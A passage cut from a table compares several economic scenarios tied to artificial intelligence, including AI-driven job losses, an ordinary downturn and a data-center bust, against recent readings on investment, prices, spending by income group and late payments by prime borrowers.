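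| Investment | AI spending may hold up while other investment weakens | Falls in most industries | Data centers fall first and furthest | Rises in many industries | Rising, with AI an important part |
| Prices | May rise early, then weaken along with pay | Inflation slows | Chips and computing get cheaper | Fall relative to pay | Up 3.8% over a year |
| Spending by income group | Well-paid employees cut back | Most groups cut back | Shareholders cut back first | All groups spend more | Top fifth spending more, others flat in the year to March |
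| Late payments by prime borrowers | Rise in cities with many office jobs, even if unemployment looks normal | Rise with unemployment | Rise where people depend on technology jobs and shares | Stay low | Little change in high-income areas |
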